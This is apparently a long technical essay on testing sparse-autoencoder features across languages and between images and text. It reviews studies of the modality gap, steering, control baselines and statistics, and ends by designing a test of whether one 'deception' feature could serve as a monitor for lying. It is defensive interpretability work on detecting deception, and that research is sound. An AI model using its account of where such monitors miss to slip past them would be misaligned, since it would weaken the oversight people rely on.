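The pairs can also show whether deception affects the feature. Suppose it fires on both pictures in 45 pairs, on only the deceptive one in 15, and on only the honest one in 5. If deception were irrelevant, the 20 pairs where it fires on only one picture would split at least this unevenly about 4% of the time. The feature probably does respond a little to deception, but it also fires on 50 honest pictures, which is too many for it to be useful as an alarm.

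Deception is hard to test this way because it is often invisible. A photograph of a man lying to his bank manager looks just like one of an ordinary conversation between them. The test set therefore needs pictures in which people can recognise the deception without a caption, and the results will apply only to visible deception.

Comparisons of whole sets of features need mismatched examples too. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the 1% of features most active on pictures of an object with the 1% most active on text about it, in the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5. The two sets overlapped for most of the objects examined, a result the paper describes as preliminary and qualitative. Some of that overlap could come from features active on almost any input. Comparing pictures of dolphins with text about skyscrapers would give a baseline,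 because those features would appear in both sets there too.

### "Cloud computing" in the sky

A label written from text can be badly wrong for images. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a text-trained autoencoder to a small vision-language model built on Gemma. They used 100 pictures from each of 100 classes and listed the most frequent features for several classes. At layer 12, the most frequent feature for pictures of clouds had a label about divine creation and celestial glory (92 of 100 pictures), and the second had a label about cloud computing and infrastructure (89 of 100).

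The labels matched other classes better. For dolphins, the top label at layer 10 was about underwater animals and marine research (88 of 100). At layer 0, it was about cooking recipes and server deployment (30 of 100), which is consistent with the poor early-layer reconstruction that Venhoff and colleagues later found in another Gemma model.

The counts don't show how specific any of these features is. Gallifant and colleagues had removed features with more than 1,000 occurrences. If each occurrence is one picture, the "cloud computing" feature could have fired on up to 911 pictures of other things, so its specificity for clouds could be anywhere from 9% to 100%.

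A "cloud computing" feature could fire on an image of the sky for at least two reasons. It might be a feature for the word "cloud" in every sense, with a label that mentions computing only because the labeler's examples did. Or it might be about computing in text, but the projector turns patches of sky into something close enough to the word "cloud" to activate it. Testing the feature on a sentence such as "A dark cloud hung over the hill" would help distinguish the two. If it fires, the label was already too narrow for text. If it doesn't, the label may be accurate for text but not for images.

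Labels written from pictures can mislead in the same way when researchers apply them to text. A labeler who saw only pictures that activate Claude's backdoor feature would probably write "hidden cameras", and nobody would think to use it to look for malicious code. Kravets and colleagues point out that even a feature for pictures of dogs is hard to label, because it might stand for dogs, one breed, or something the dogs are doing.

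### Does the feature do anything on images?

A feature may fire on a picture without affecting the model's description of it. Kravets and colleagues tested this by editing the image tokens that covered an object. They subtracted a text feature's direction to remove the object, or added another feature's direction to replace it, then used a language model to judge the new description.

In the model trained to fit the text autoencoder, with DINOv2 as the encoder, 4 of 100 removals and 13 of 100 replacements failed. With an ordinary projector, 88 removals and 97 replacements failed. These failures may not show that the features lack a shared role in ordinary models, because the edits were in the first three layers, where ordinary image tokens do not yet fit text features. Edits in later layers might have worked better.

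There is some evidence that text features can work on images without a specially trained projector. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) finds the features most active on words for a visual concept, uses a language model to discard irrelevant ones, and averages the rest into one direction per layer. According to the title, steering with text directions can improve how a model handles images. Because each direction is an average, the result is evidence about a group of features, not any single one.

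For harm, the closest thing to a systematic test is the study by Li and colleagues, who searched each model for neurons that cause it to refuse. They found 48 to 130 such neurons per model using written requests, but only zero to nine using harmful pictures with a neutral prompt, even though they searched more parts of the model for the pictures.

When the researchers held the neurons found with text at their average value on safe requests, refusals of harmful pictures fell by about 20 percentage points on average. Neurons found with text therefore also affect refusals when the harm is in the picture. Neurons found with pictures had no consistent effect on new pictures.

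The study by Li and colleagues is better evidence than a handful of striking photographs, but it examines neurons rather than autoencoder features. The researchers also selected the neurons for their effect on refusal, so the neurons may respond to the decision to refuse rather than to the harm itself. The study covers harmful requests in general, whereas a monitor for lying needs a feature for deception.

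None of these studies measures how often a text-trained "deception" feature fires on deceptive pictures and on matched honest ones. Li and colleagues' images would be a good starting point for testing a "harm" feature, because they already include blank, safe and written-word conditions. Testing a "deception" feature would first require collecting suitable pictures.

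## Is the split between text features and image features in the model or in the tool?

The experiments in the previous section took features found in text and looked for them in images. Researchers can also train one autoencoder on images and text together. When they do this with models such as CLIP, most features fire on images or on text but rarely on both. The model may represent dogs in pictures and dogs in words separately, or the autoencoder may have split a single "dog" feature in two.

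### Two regions in one space

CLIP has two encoders, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a single list of numbers, called an embedding. Training pulls a picture's embedding towards its own caption's embedding and away from those of other captions, so one might expect a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" to have nearly the same embedding.

*Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2022 study by Liang and colleagues with showing that image and text embeddings often lie in separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which a flat boundary separates the two kinds of embedding perfectly.

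A gap need not harm the model's ability to match pictures with captions. Suppose every picture's embedding contains the same extra component $\mathbf{c}$. The picture's similarity to a caption $\mathbf{y}$ is then

$$(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c}) \cdot \mathbf{y} = \mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{y} + \mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{y}$$

If $\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{y}$ is the same for every caption, the captions rank in the same order as they would without $\mathbf{c}$.

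The gap exists before anyone trains an autoencoder, so it is a property of the model. But it doesn't show that the model represents each concept twice, because the representations of pictures and captions could differ by a constant offset and still share one direction for dogs.

Yan and colleagues also looked for a split in CLIP's own 1,024 dimensions, without an autoencoder. Removing the 426 dimensions that leaned most towards images lowered accuracy on an image task from 77.6% to 75.0%, but removing 426 random dimensions lowered it to 75.7%. Removing the 554 that leaned towards text lowered accuracy on a text task by 3 percentage points, compared with 2 for random ones. The individual dimensions are therefore only slightly specialised, if at all.

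### What the modality score measures

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, use a modality score to measure which kind of input a feature belongs to:

$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{image}}}{\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{image}} + \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{text}}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the feature's average activation over all inputs of one kind, including those where it doesn't fire. A feature that fires only on images scores 1, and one that fires only on text scores 0.

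Suppose a feature fires on 30% of images with an activation of 3 and on 10% of texts with an activation of 1. Its average activation is 0.9 on images and 0.1 on texts, so it scores 0.9. That makes it look image-specific, but if only a tenth of the texts mention its concept, it may be firing on every text that does.

Captions also leave things out. If 30% of pictures contain something red but only 10% of captions mention it, a feature that detects red perfectly and responds equally strongly to pictures and captions will score 0.75.

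A score of 0.5 can also mislead, because a feature that fires on dogs in pictures and on plural nouns in captions could easily get that score. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, propose a score that would expose such a feature. They use a separate model to measure how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to the texts that activate it.

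### Nearly every feature has a side

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained autoencoders on embeddings of captioned photographs from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. In all four models, the modality scores clustered near 0 and 1. Some features scored around 0.5, but they accounted for very little of the total activation.

Most features in these dictionaries hardly matter to the reconstruction. The study calls a feature's average activation its energy, and 512 of the 4,096 features carried about 99% of the total. (Dhimoïla and colleagues use the same word for the average squared activation.)

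The researchers also checked whether the autoencoder finds the same features each time. They trained it five times on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, changing only the random starting point. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in another, choosing the pairs that made the directions most similar overall. The average cosine similarity of the pairs, which they call stability, was only 0.16. For the 512 highest-energy features from each run, it was 0.92.

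If both figures use the same feature pairing, the other 3,584 features barely agreed, with an average similarity of (0.16 × 4,096 − 0.92 × 512) / 3,584 ≈ 0.05.

The finding that common features belong to one modality therefore holds across training runs. Papadimitriou and colleagues also found rare features that clearly stood for something, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, but a second run may not find them again. A feature for deception would probably be rare too, so one dictionary is weak evidence about whether the model shares that concept between pictures and text.

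The mix of training data matters most for rare features. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained autoencoders on seven mixtures, from five images per text to five texts per image. As with languages, the more common kind of input got more features. If image features outnumber text features, the reason may therefore be the autoencoder's training mixture rather than the model.

The highest-energy features stayed much the same in every mixture. The evidence is mainly two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries, which are less precise than the stability scores. They are still good evidence that rebalancing the data would not remove the split among common features.

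### Neutral directions, one-sided firing

Many features that fire only on images or only on text have directions that barely separate the two. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by projecting the embeddings onto each feature's direction and checking how well the result separated images from text. A direction independent of modality would classify inputs correctly 50% of the time.

Many directions were close to 50%, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. High-energy features were often, but far from always, near 100%.

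A feature can fire on a picture but not on its caption even when its encoder direction is nearly neutral between images and text. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 3 for every picture and −3 for every caption, and the second measures how much the input is about dogs. A "dog" feature has encoder weights (0.1, 1), about 84 degrees from the modality direction, and fires when the weighted sum exceeds 1. A picture of a dog with embedding (3, 1) gives 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so the feature fires. Its caption, with embedding (−3, 1), gives −0.3 + 1 = 0.7, so the feature doesn't fire.

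In this example, the model represents dogs equally strongly in text and images, and the split comes entirely from the autoencoder's threshold. Papadimitriou and colleagues explain their result this way. The explanation is plausible, but the classifier test doesn't show how much of the split the threshold accounts for.

### Bridges between features

If pictures and captions activate different features, the model's ability to match them must come from similarities between those features' directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure this with a bridge score for each pair of features:

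$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[a_i^{\,\text{image}}\, a_j^{\,\text{text}}\right] \times (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)$$

The average is over matched pictures and captions, and $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$ measures how similar the two directions are. The bridge scores for all pairs of features add up to the average similarity between the reconstructed pictures and their reconstructed captions, so each score is one pair's contribution to that total.

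The strongest bridges often make sense. An image feature for surfboards, for example, connects to a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

A high bridge score doesn't prove that two features share a meaning. Suppose an image feature for surfboards and a text feature for surfing fire together on 5% of matched pairs, with activations of 2 and 3, and their directions have a similarity of 0.5. Their bridge score is 0.05 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.15. Two unrelated features with the same activations that each fire on 80% of inputs would fire together on 64% of pairs by chance, so even with a similarity of 0.05, their score would be 0.64 × 6 × 0.05 = 0.19. Using the correlation between activations instead of their average product would remove this error.

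### A different encoder finds more shared features

The best evidence that the autoencoder causes part of the split comes from changing how it selects features. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an autoencoder around matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects features one at a time. It finds the feature that best fits the embedding, subtracts that feature's contribution, then finds the best fit to what remains.

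In the toy example, matching pursuit would first select a feature for "picture" or "caption", because modality is the largest part of the embedding. Subtracting that feature's contribution leaves (0, 1) in both cases. The "dog" feature then fits the picture and the caption equally well, so it fires on both.

Costa and colleagues trained this autoencoder and standard ones on equal numbers of images and captions. With CLIP, the standard autoencoders' modality scores were concentrated at the extremes, while matching pursuit produced a much flatter distribution with many features in the middle. The other three models gave similar results. Costa and colleagues hypothesize that the explanation is the same as in the toy example.

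Matching pursuit was trained only to reconstruct embeddings using few features. Its objective does not reward a feature for firing on both a picture and its caption, so it was not designed to produce the extra shared features. Every autoencoder used the same embeddings, so the difference in shared features must come from the tool.

This doesn't mean the matching pursuit result is correct. Costa and colleagues designed their autoencoder for concepts arranged in a hierarchy and warn that it may work poorly for other structures. A feature with a middling modality score may also mean different things in images and text.

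### Methods that reward sharing

Other researchers have trained autoencoders specifically to find shared features. Kaushik and colleagues call a dictionary split if inputs from different modalities never activate any of the same features. Standard dictionaries are nearly, but not completely, split.

Their remedy adds a penalty for each matched picture and caption:

$$\sum_i \sqrt{(a_i^{\,\text{image}})^2 + (a_i^{\,\text{text}})^2}$$

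The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 if the picture and caption activate different features at 1 each, but only √2 ≈ 1.41 if both activate the same feature at 1. During training, the method also hides the same random set of features from both, so they can activate only the features that remain.

Kaushik and colleagues classified pictures from the CIFAR-10 image set by comparing their feature activations with those of the class names. Accuracy was 65.7% with a standard autoencoder, 84.2% with the new dictionary, and 91.6% with CLIP's own embeddings. As intended, the new dictionary preserves much more of CLIP's existing alignment between images and text than the standard autoencoder does.

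It also gave better labels. Kaushik and colleagues named each feature after the word or phrase whose CLIP embedding was closest to its direction, then listed the features that contributed most to a classifier for blonde hair. The standard dictionary's list included "cactus" and "heron", while the names in the new dictionary's list were mostly about blonde hair.

Since training rewards the autoencoder for using the same features in both modalities, finding many shared features is no evidence that the model itself shares them. Kaushik and colleagues prove that a split dictionary can always be replaced by one with better alignment, but their construction adds one feature per matched pair. With a million pairs, a dictionary of 8,192 features would grow to more than a million, and most of them might not correspond to anything we would call a concept.

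Dhimoïla and colleagues also encourage sharing, but more weakly. They start from matching pursuit and add a small term that favours similar feature activations on a picture and its caption. They reason that a shared concept should have the same average squared activation in both.

They checked on artificial data whether this term creates shared features that aren't there. When shared concepts had different directions in the two modalities, the autoencoder recovered the true features with a matching accuracy of about 0.82, with or without the term. When the directions were the same, the term raised accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52. This is reassuring, but real embeddings may depart from the assumption in ways the artificial data did not include.

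Dhimoïla and colleagues calculated how much of the alignment between pictures and captions in six real models came from shared features, relative to features specific to one modality. With the added term, this ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.23 in the smaller of two CLIP models. The paper describes the increase as more than tenfold across models, but its figures show an increase that large only in this model. In the other five, the ratio rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9.

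The figures without the term are more informative. In four of the six models, the ratio was already above 1, so shared features accounted for most of the alignment even though nothing in training had rewarded them.

Removing the one-modality features nearly closed the modality gap. In five of the models, it reduced retrieval performance very little, whether or not training had included the extra term, but the smaller CLIP model lost more. All these results apply to the autoencoder's reconstructions, which omitted 12% to 26% of the variance in the embeddings.

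*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) also tries to shape the shared features during training, in its case by imposing structure on the visual side.

### One concept, two directions

The split may also be in the model itself. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that models often represent the same concept along different directions in pictures and text. If so, an autoencoder that gives each direction its own feature describes the model accurately.

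Lee and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on images and captions, then looked for image and text features that fired together on matched pairs. For one pair of baseball features, the correlation was 0.67, but the cosine similarity of their directions was only 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. In all four models tested, the directions usually differed even among pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8.

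Training on reconstruction favours a split when a concept has different directions for text and images. Suppose the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Two features can reconstruct both exactly, while a single feature halfway between them loses (1 − 0.6)/2 = 20% of the squared length of each. Lee and colleagues prove that, when concepts are rare and the dictionary is large enough, the best solution gives every direction its own feature. A strong enough reward for sharing will merge the two, but it makes reconstruction less accurate.

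Some of the measured difference may come from the autoencoders rather than the model. Papadimitriou and colleagues' dictionaries matched only partly even when trained on identical data, and rare features hardly matched at all. The 0.58 similarity for baseball would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity between baseball features from two separately trained image autoencoders.

Lee and colleagues also prove that a modality gap implies at least one concept with two directions. But the proof assumes that a picture and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. The caption "a dog" omits the grass, the light and the camera angle in the picture, and those omissions could produce a gap even if text and images shared one direction for dogs.

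They solve this by keeping the two autoencoders separate and renumbering the text features afterwards, so that features that fire together get the same number. The table compares this with other methods on CLIP. Retrieval is the share of pictures for which a correct caption ranked first when the researchers compared only the feature activations.

| Method | Rewards sharing? | Reconstruction error | Retrieval | ImageNet accuracy |
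|---|---|---|---|---|
| One autoencoder | No | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One autoencoder, Dhimoïla and colleagues' term | Yes | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| One autoencoder, Kaushik and colleagues' penalty | Yes | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate autoencoders | No | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate autoencoders, matched afterwards | Only in the matching | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Renumbering the features raised retrieval from zero to 16% without changing their directions. Features that look completely split can therefore correspond closely across modalities. The matching step uses paired data to find this correspondence, so the match doesn't show that the model uses one direction for each concept.

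Dhimoïla and colleagues' term did slightly worse here than no term, but its results varied so much between runs that the difference may be noise. Lee and colleagues also used a TopK autoencoder rather than matching pursuit, so they did not directly test the original method.

### What the model itself contains

The modality gap and the correspondence between pictures and captions are real properties of these models. The number of shared features may not be, and nobody can determine it from an autoencoder's dictionary, because different autoencoders give different numbers for the same embeddings.

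Whether a particular concept is shared may also have no single answer. The two baseball directions, for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so each can be written as 0.89 of a common direction plus or minus 0.46 of a direction at right angles to it. A dictionary could describe the picture's embedding exactly with either a single "baseball in pictures" feature or a shared "baseball" feature plus a correction for pictures.

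The ordinary sparsity penalty favours the split version, just as it can favour a separate feature for deception in Serbian. But if the same correction applies to every concept, a single "picture" feature can supply it for all of them, and the shared version may then have a lower training loss. The version a researcher finds depends partly on how the model arranges its concepts and partly on the autoencoder's training objective.

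### From CLIP to models that generate text

These results may not apply to generative models such as Claude or LLaVA. CLIP encodes images and text separately and only compares the encoders' outputs, so a gap between the two kinds of representation does little harm to its performance. In LLaVA, image and text tokens pass through the same layers, and the model has to use the image tokens to choose its words. This may lead it to represent both in the same way, at least in later layers, which would be consistent with text-trained features firing on images there.

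Papadimitriou and colleagues studied four models, including AIMv2, which their paper describes as autoregressive, meaning that it learns by predicting the next piece of its input. But they analysed its joint embedding space, as they did for the other three, so the result gives little evidence about features inside a model that is writing an answer. Dhimoïla and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both leave generative models to future work.

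The overlap that *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* found in LLaVA 1.5 is preliminary evidence that text and images share features. *Line of Sight* (2025) is a better starting point. It trained autoencoders inside the text decoder of LLaVA-Next on 1.5 billion tokens from captioned images, balanced between image and text. The training objective included only reconstruction and sparsity, so any shared features were not built in by design.

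Modality scores from such a model would need careful interpretation because they average over tokens. Suppose a "dog" feature fires equally strongly on 50 of the 256 tokens in a picture and on 1 of the 12 tokens in its caption. The averages are in the ratio 0.195 to 0.083, which gives a score of 0.70, even though the feature has detected the dog in both the picture and the caption.

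## How can a claim about a shared feature be tested?

If a model uses one feature for deception in both English and Swahili, changing that feature should have a similar effect in both languages. To test this with steering, a researcher finds the feature using English text, turns it up while the model answers a Swahili prompt, and measures whether the answer becomes more deceptive.

### Twenty-two recurring features, one strong effect

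*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between features firing in several languages and having an effect in them. It started from *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), which reported features in Gemma 2 that fire when a prompt asks for a translation. Turning up either of two such features improved translation in four language pairs, but every prompt and source sentence in those tests was in English.

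Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search in four settings: English to Chinese, Chinese to English, and Chinese to Japanese with the instruction in either Chinese or English. In Gemma 2 2B, 22 features passed in all four. The researchers then took 862 sentences not used in the search. They either doubled a feature's activation or set it to zero on the last token of each prompt, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality.

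One feature, in layer 10, behaved as if it controlled translation. Doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four settings, and setting it to zero lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. It also helped in 19 settings not used in the search. The other 21 features had small or inconsistent effects, and a few lowered the score sharply. Doubling one feature in layer 25 cut the Chinese-to-English score by almost 20 points.

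The count was the same in Gemma 3 4B, with 22 recurring features and one that stood out. But the table for that model also lists six weaker features whose effects had the expected sign in all eight tests (four settings, each with doubling and zeroing). If signs were coin flips, this would happen once in 256 times for a given feature, so we'd expect about 0.09 such features among 22. This figure is rough because the tests share sentences, but more than one feature probably has a real effect, even though only one effect is large enough to stand out.

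Doubling or zeroing a feature's activation has no effect if the activation is already zero, as when a "deception" feature is inactive on a Swahili prompt. Adding a fixed amount to the activation tests whether later layers respond to the feature in Swahili. If only the addition has an effect, the model can use the feature in Swahili but normally doesn't.

### Very large activations

Templeton and colleagues held their Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation. A change that large can put the model in a state that no real text produces. Suppose the model's activation vector on a token has length 100, and a feature at right angles to it normally reaches 8. Adding 8 in the feature's direction turns the vector by about 5 degrees, while adding 80 turns it by about 39. The model's subsequent behavior may reflect the size of the change more than the meaning of the feature.

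Nguyen and colleagues varied the dose for their two best features. The benefit typically peaked at two to three times the normal activation, then levelled off or reversed. A researcher who had tried only a large multiple might have concluded that the feature harms translation. Testing several doses, most of them within the feature's normal range, shows its effect much more accurately.

Damage to fluency is a particular problem in a test for deception, because garbled answers contain false statements. Suppose turning up a "deception" feature raises the share of Swahili answers judged deceptive from 10% to 40%, and turning up a randomly chosen feature to the same strength raises it to 25%. Then only 15 points of the 30-percentage-point increase are specific to the "deception" feature.

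### A new language or a new meaning?

Steering can also change the output language, which is easy to mistake for a change in meaning. Chou and colleagues tried to change the language deliberately by steering one feature at a time, chosen using translated sentence pairs. As the model continued 500 English prompts, they shifted the feature's activation by its average difference between English and the target language. They judged the results with an automatic language identifier and with LaBSE, which scores how similar two texts are in meaning, even across languages. For comparison, they asked the instruction-trained version of the model to write in the target language.

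The table gives their best results for Gemma 2 9B. An output in the wrong language got a similarity of zero, so the reported averages depend on both language and meaning. The last two rows remove the effect of these zeros by dividing each average by the share of outputs in the right language.

| | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language, steering | 98% | 94% | 89% | 85% |
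| Right language, prompt | 36% | 60% | 79% | 63% |
| Reported similarity, steering | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reported similarity, prompt | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Similarity when in the right language, steering | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Similarity when in the right language, prompt | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Steering was much better than prompting at producing the right language. But among outputs in the right language, the prompted ones stayed closer to the original prompt, assuming the researchers scored both sets the same way. Some of that closeness may mean little, since a model that merely translated the prompt would score very well.

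Because two unsteered English continuations of one prompt had a similarity of only 0.456, Chou and colleagues conclude that steering can preserve meaning. But that figure compares two outputs with each other, while the steering scores compare an output with its prompt, so it is a doubtful baseline for those scores.

Their printed examples show flaws that the automatic scores can miss. Without steering, the model wrote that artificial intelligence is important because it can help us solve problems. Steered into Spanish, it wrote that artificial intelligence is important because it is the intelligence that human beings have. Another Spanish continuation expresses the hope that opportunities to learn will remain "accesibles y accesibles" (accessible and accessible). A language identifier would label both continuations as Spanish. The researchers acknowledge that their measures don't fully reflect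 human judgements of fluency or meaning.

### Subtracting the effect of a control task

A control task shows how much of an effect would have occurred without the thing under study. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) used three such tasks to study translation. It examined attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, rather than autoencoder features, but the method also applies to features.

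The study measured how much more probability the model assigned to a correct translation after its true source sentence than after a different one. It then estimated each head's contribution to that difference, using 100 sentences in each of 56 translation directions. Because a head could contribute for reasons unrelated to translation, the study also used controls.

| Control task | What subtracting its effect removes |
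|---|---|
| Copying: the source and the target are the same sentence in the same language | The general ability to match a text to its source |
| Unrelated sentences in two languages: neither source matches the target | Reactions to swapping any sentence for another, and help with writing the target language |
| Unrelated sentences in one language | The same reactions when the language doesn't change |

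Brinton and colleagues report ratios rather than differences. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average effect in real translation was 3.0 times the effect in the control, which used unrelated sentences in two languages. For the ten leading heads, the ratio was 5.2. Subtracting the control would therefore leave about two-thirds of the average effect and 81% of the effect of the leading heads.

Subtraction still does not fully isolate translation. Disabling the ten heads that most favoured correct translations into each language lowered translation scores about twice as much as disabling random heads in the same layers. But it also made the model worse at telling right from wrong answers in multiple-choice questions that involved no translation. *Translation Heads* (2026) separates language from meaning more directly by using two kinds of corrupted prompt. One isolates the choice of target language, and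 the other isolates the equivalence of the two sentences.

*Language Defaults Before Content* subtracted the effect of one intervention from that of another. The study used passages that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another. It copied the model's activity on the last token of the prompt it translates well into the prompt it translates badly, a technique called patching. It then patched in activity from a different passage, which carries the target language and the task but the wrong content.

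Patching activity into prompts with a non-English target raised the match with the English reference translation by about 20 points more at layer 16 than at layer 15. The source passage made almost no difference to this gain (matched minus mismatched was −0.02 points). The whole improvement came from switching the output to English, but without the mismatched passages as a control, a researcher might have attributed it to meaning.

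One layer later, the passage's content began to affect the translation. When both prompts had the same target language, the matching passage improved the score by 1.8 points and the mismatched one lowered it by 2.4. More than half of this 4.2-point gap therefore comes from the wrong content making the translation worse. An average over all passages lowered the score by only 0.3 points, so the matching passage's advantage over that control is about half as large. When an effect is measured by subtracting a control, the result also includes any effect the control itself has on the score.

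A failed steering experiment is harder to interpret than a successful one. Patching the full activity in that study switched between 76% and 97% of outputs to English, while steering with hand-checked autoencoder features left the share between 0% and 5%. The model had a signal for English at that point, but the chosen features didn't capture it. If steering with a "deception" feature has no effect in Swahili, the cause may be the autoencoder rather than the model.

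### What would fire anyway?

Tests that only observe when a feature fires also need baselines. The simplest is unrelated text in the same language. Karne paired each sentence with an unrelated one in the same language and script, with lengths within three words of each other. A feature that fires on half of deceptive Swahili texts may be detecting deception if it fires on only 4% of unrelated Swahili texts, but the result is no evidence of that if it fires on half of the unrelated texts too.

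A more demanding baseline is an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens, then used a language model to label 100 of its features and test the labels.

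In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions did worse relative to the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a separate control, which kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

The result is plausible because a random network still gives the word "papers" a consistent starting vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "papers", and one did. Such features are very easy to label. In the trained models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random ones they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that a good average label score is weak evidence that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

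The experiment did not compare languages, but its random-network baseline would be useful for doing so. English and Swahili share an alphabet, and translations share names, numbers and punctuation. A random network's feature for "Obama" would fire on both the English and Swahili versions of a news story and could count as multilingual. If 30% of a trained model's features fire on both versions and 12% of a random model's do, shared tokens could account for much of the overlap.

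### How many misses are normal?

Even in English, features miss some of the text they should fire on, so a feature's miss rate in Swahili is hard to interpret without its miss rate in English. Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity in Gemma 2 2B using texts that a language model had written to resemble each feature's own examples. On average, features missed 6% to 8% of these texts in dictionaries of about 65,000 features (sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94) and 13% to 15% in dictionaries of a million (0.85 to 0.87).

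Sensitivity also fell as dictionary size grew in all seven autoencoder designs compared, and it rose when more features fired per token. A researcher who moves to a larger dictionary to find a feature for a rare concept may therefore get one that fires less reliably.

These averages are probably too favourable, because the study excluded rare features and features that failed on shortened examples. These exclusions removed 51% of the features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest. A "deception" feature could easily be among those removed.

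Good label scores don't replace this measurement. Across 2,061 features, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

### Separate data and honest intervals

A researcher who tries many settings and reports the best one will overstate a feature's reliability. Suppose the researcher measures how often a feature detects deception, using all 60 combinations of 4 layers, 3 pooling rules and 5 thresholds on the same 50 deceptive texts. If every combination had a true detection rate of 70% and the results were independent, the best would score about 85% by luck. Real results are correlated, so the inflation would be smaller, but the only reliable way to remove it is to test the chosen setting on new texts.

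A researcher can use held-out concepts to check whether a procedure works beyond the concepts used to develop it. To test a claim about deception, for example, the researcher chooses the layer, pooling rule and threshold using other concepts, such as threats and apologies, and then applies them unchanged to deception.

Confidence intervals can be too narrow when they treat related observations as independent. Suppose a study tests 20 features on 50 Swahili sentences each and finds that they miss 30% of the 1,000 feature-sentence pairs. Treating the pairs as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But if ten of the features miss 10% and the other ten miss 50%, the result depends heavily on which 20 features the study included, and the margin should be about 9 points.

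Karne handled this with a clustered bootstrap. The procedure draws features at random, with replacement, keeps all of each drawn feature's test sentences, recalculates the miss rate, and repeats this 10,000 times. At layer 53, the miss rate for Cyrillic Serbian was 34.6%, with an interval from 30.7% to 38.6%. Treating all the pairs as independent led to the same conclusions but gave narrower intervals.

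The right cluster depends on the claim. A claim about features in general needs clusters of features. For a claim about one particular feature, each scenario in the test is a cluster, because rewordings of the same story are not independent.

### A test for one "deception" feature

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a feature from a vision-language model's autoencoder represents deception in English, Swahili and images. The researcher first needs to define the claim, which here is that the feature fires when a text or picture shows someone deliberately misleading someone else. The test does not measure whether the model itself is lying.

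The researcher states the hypothesis as a set of pass criteria before running any tests. The 95% interval for sensitivity must lie above 60% in each of English, Swahili and pictures. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate must lie below 25% on each type of matched negative. Turning up the feature must also make Swahili answers more deceptive than turning up a random feature does.

The researcher compares 20 candidate features on 40 scenarios and 40 pairs of pictures, picks one, and fixes the layer and threshold. The final test uses none of these scenarios or pictures.

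The final test has 200 new scenarios. English speakers and Swahili speakers write 100 each, and translators put each scenario into the other language. The test therefore includes both native and translated Swahili, and every Swahili scenario has an English version to show whether the scenario itself is harder. Characters have different names in the two languages so that a shared name can't make the feature fire on both.

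*Matched negatives.* Each scenario has three versions of similar length.

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Deception | Juma knows that his goat is sick. He tells the buyer that it is healthy. |
| Honest mistake | Juma doesn't know that his goat is sick. He tells the buyer that it is healthy. |
| Fiction | Juma plays a farmer on stage. He tells another actor that a wooden goat is healthy. |

The fiction version contains a false statement that nobody is supposed to believe. A novel in which one character cheats another would count as deception under this definition, so it can't serve as a negative example.

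The picture set has 100 pairs of images with no readable words, all shown with the same neutral prompt. In one pair, the first image shows a shopper swapping a price tag behind the shopkeeper's back, and the second shows the shopkeeper changing the tag.

The autoencoder encodes each token, and the researcher pools the results by giving each text or picture its highest token activation. The researcher sets the threshold separately for English, Swahili and pictures, so that the feature fires on 5% of 1,000 ordinary items of similar token length. This corrects for differences in token count, but a feature may pass the test only because Swahili has a lower threshold. Anyone using such a feature as an alarm would also need to set the lower Swahili threshold.

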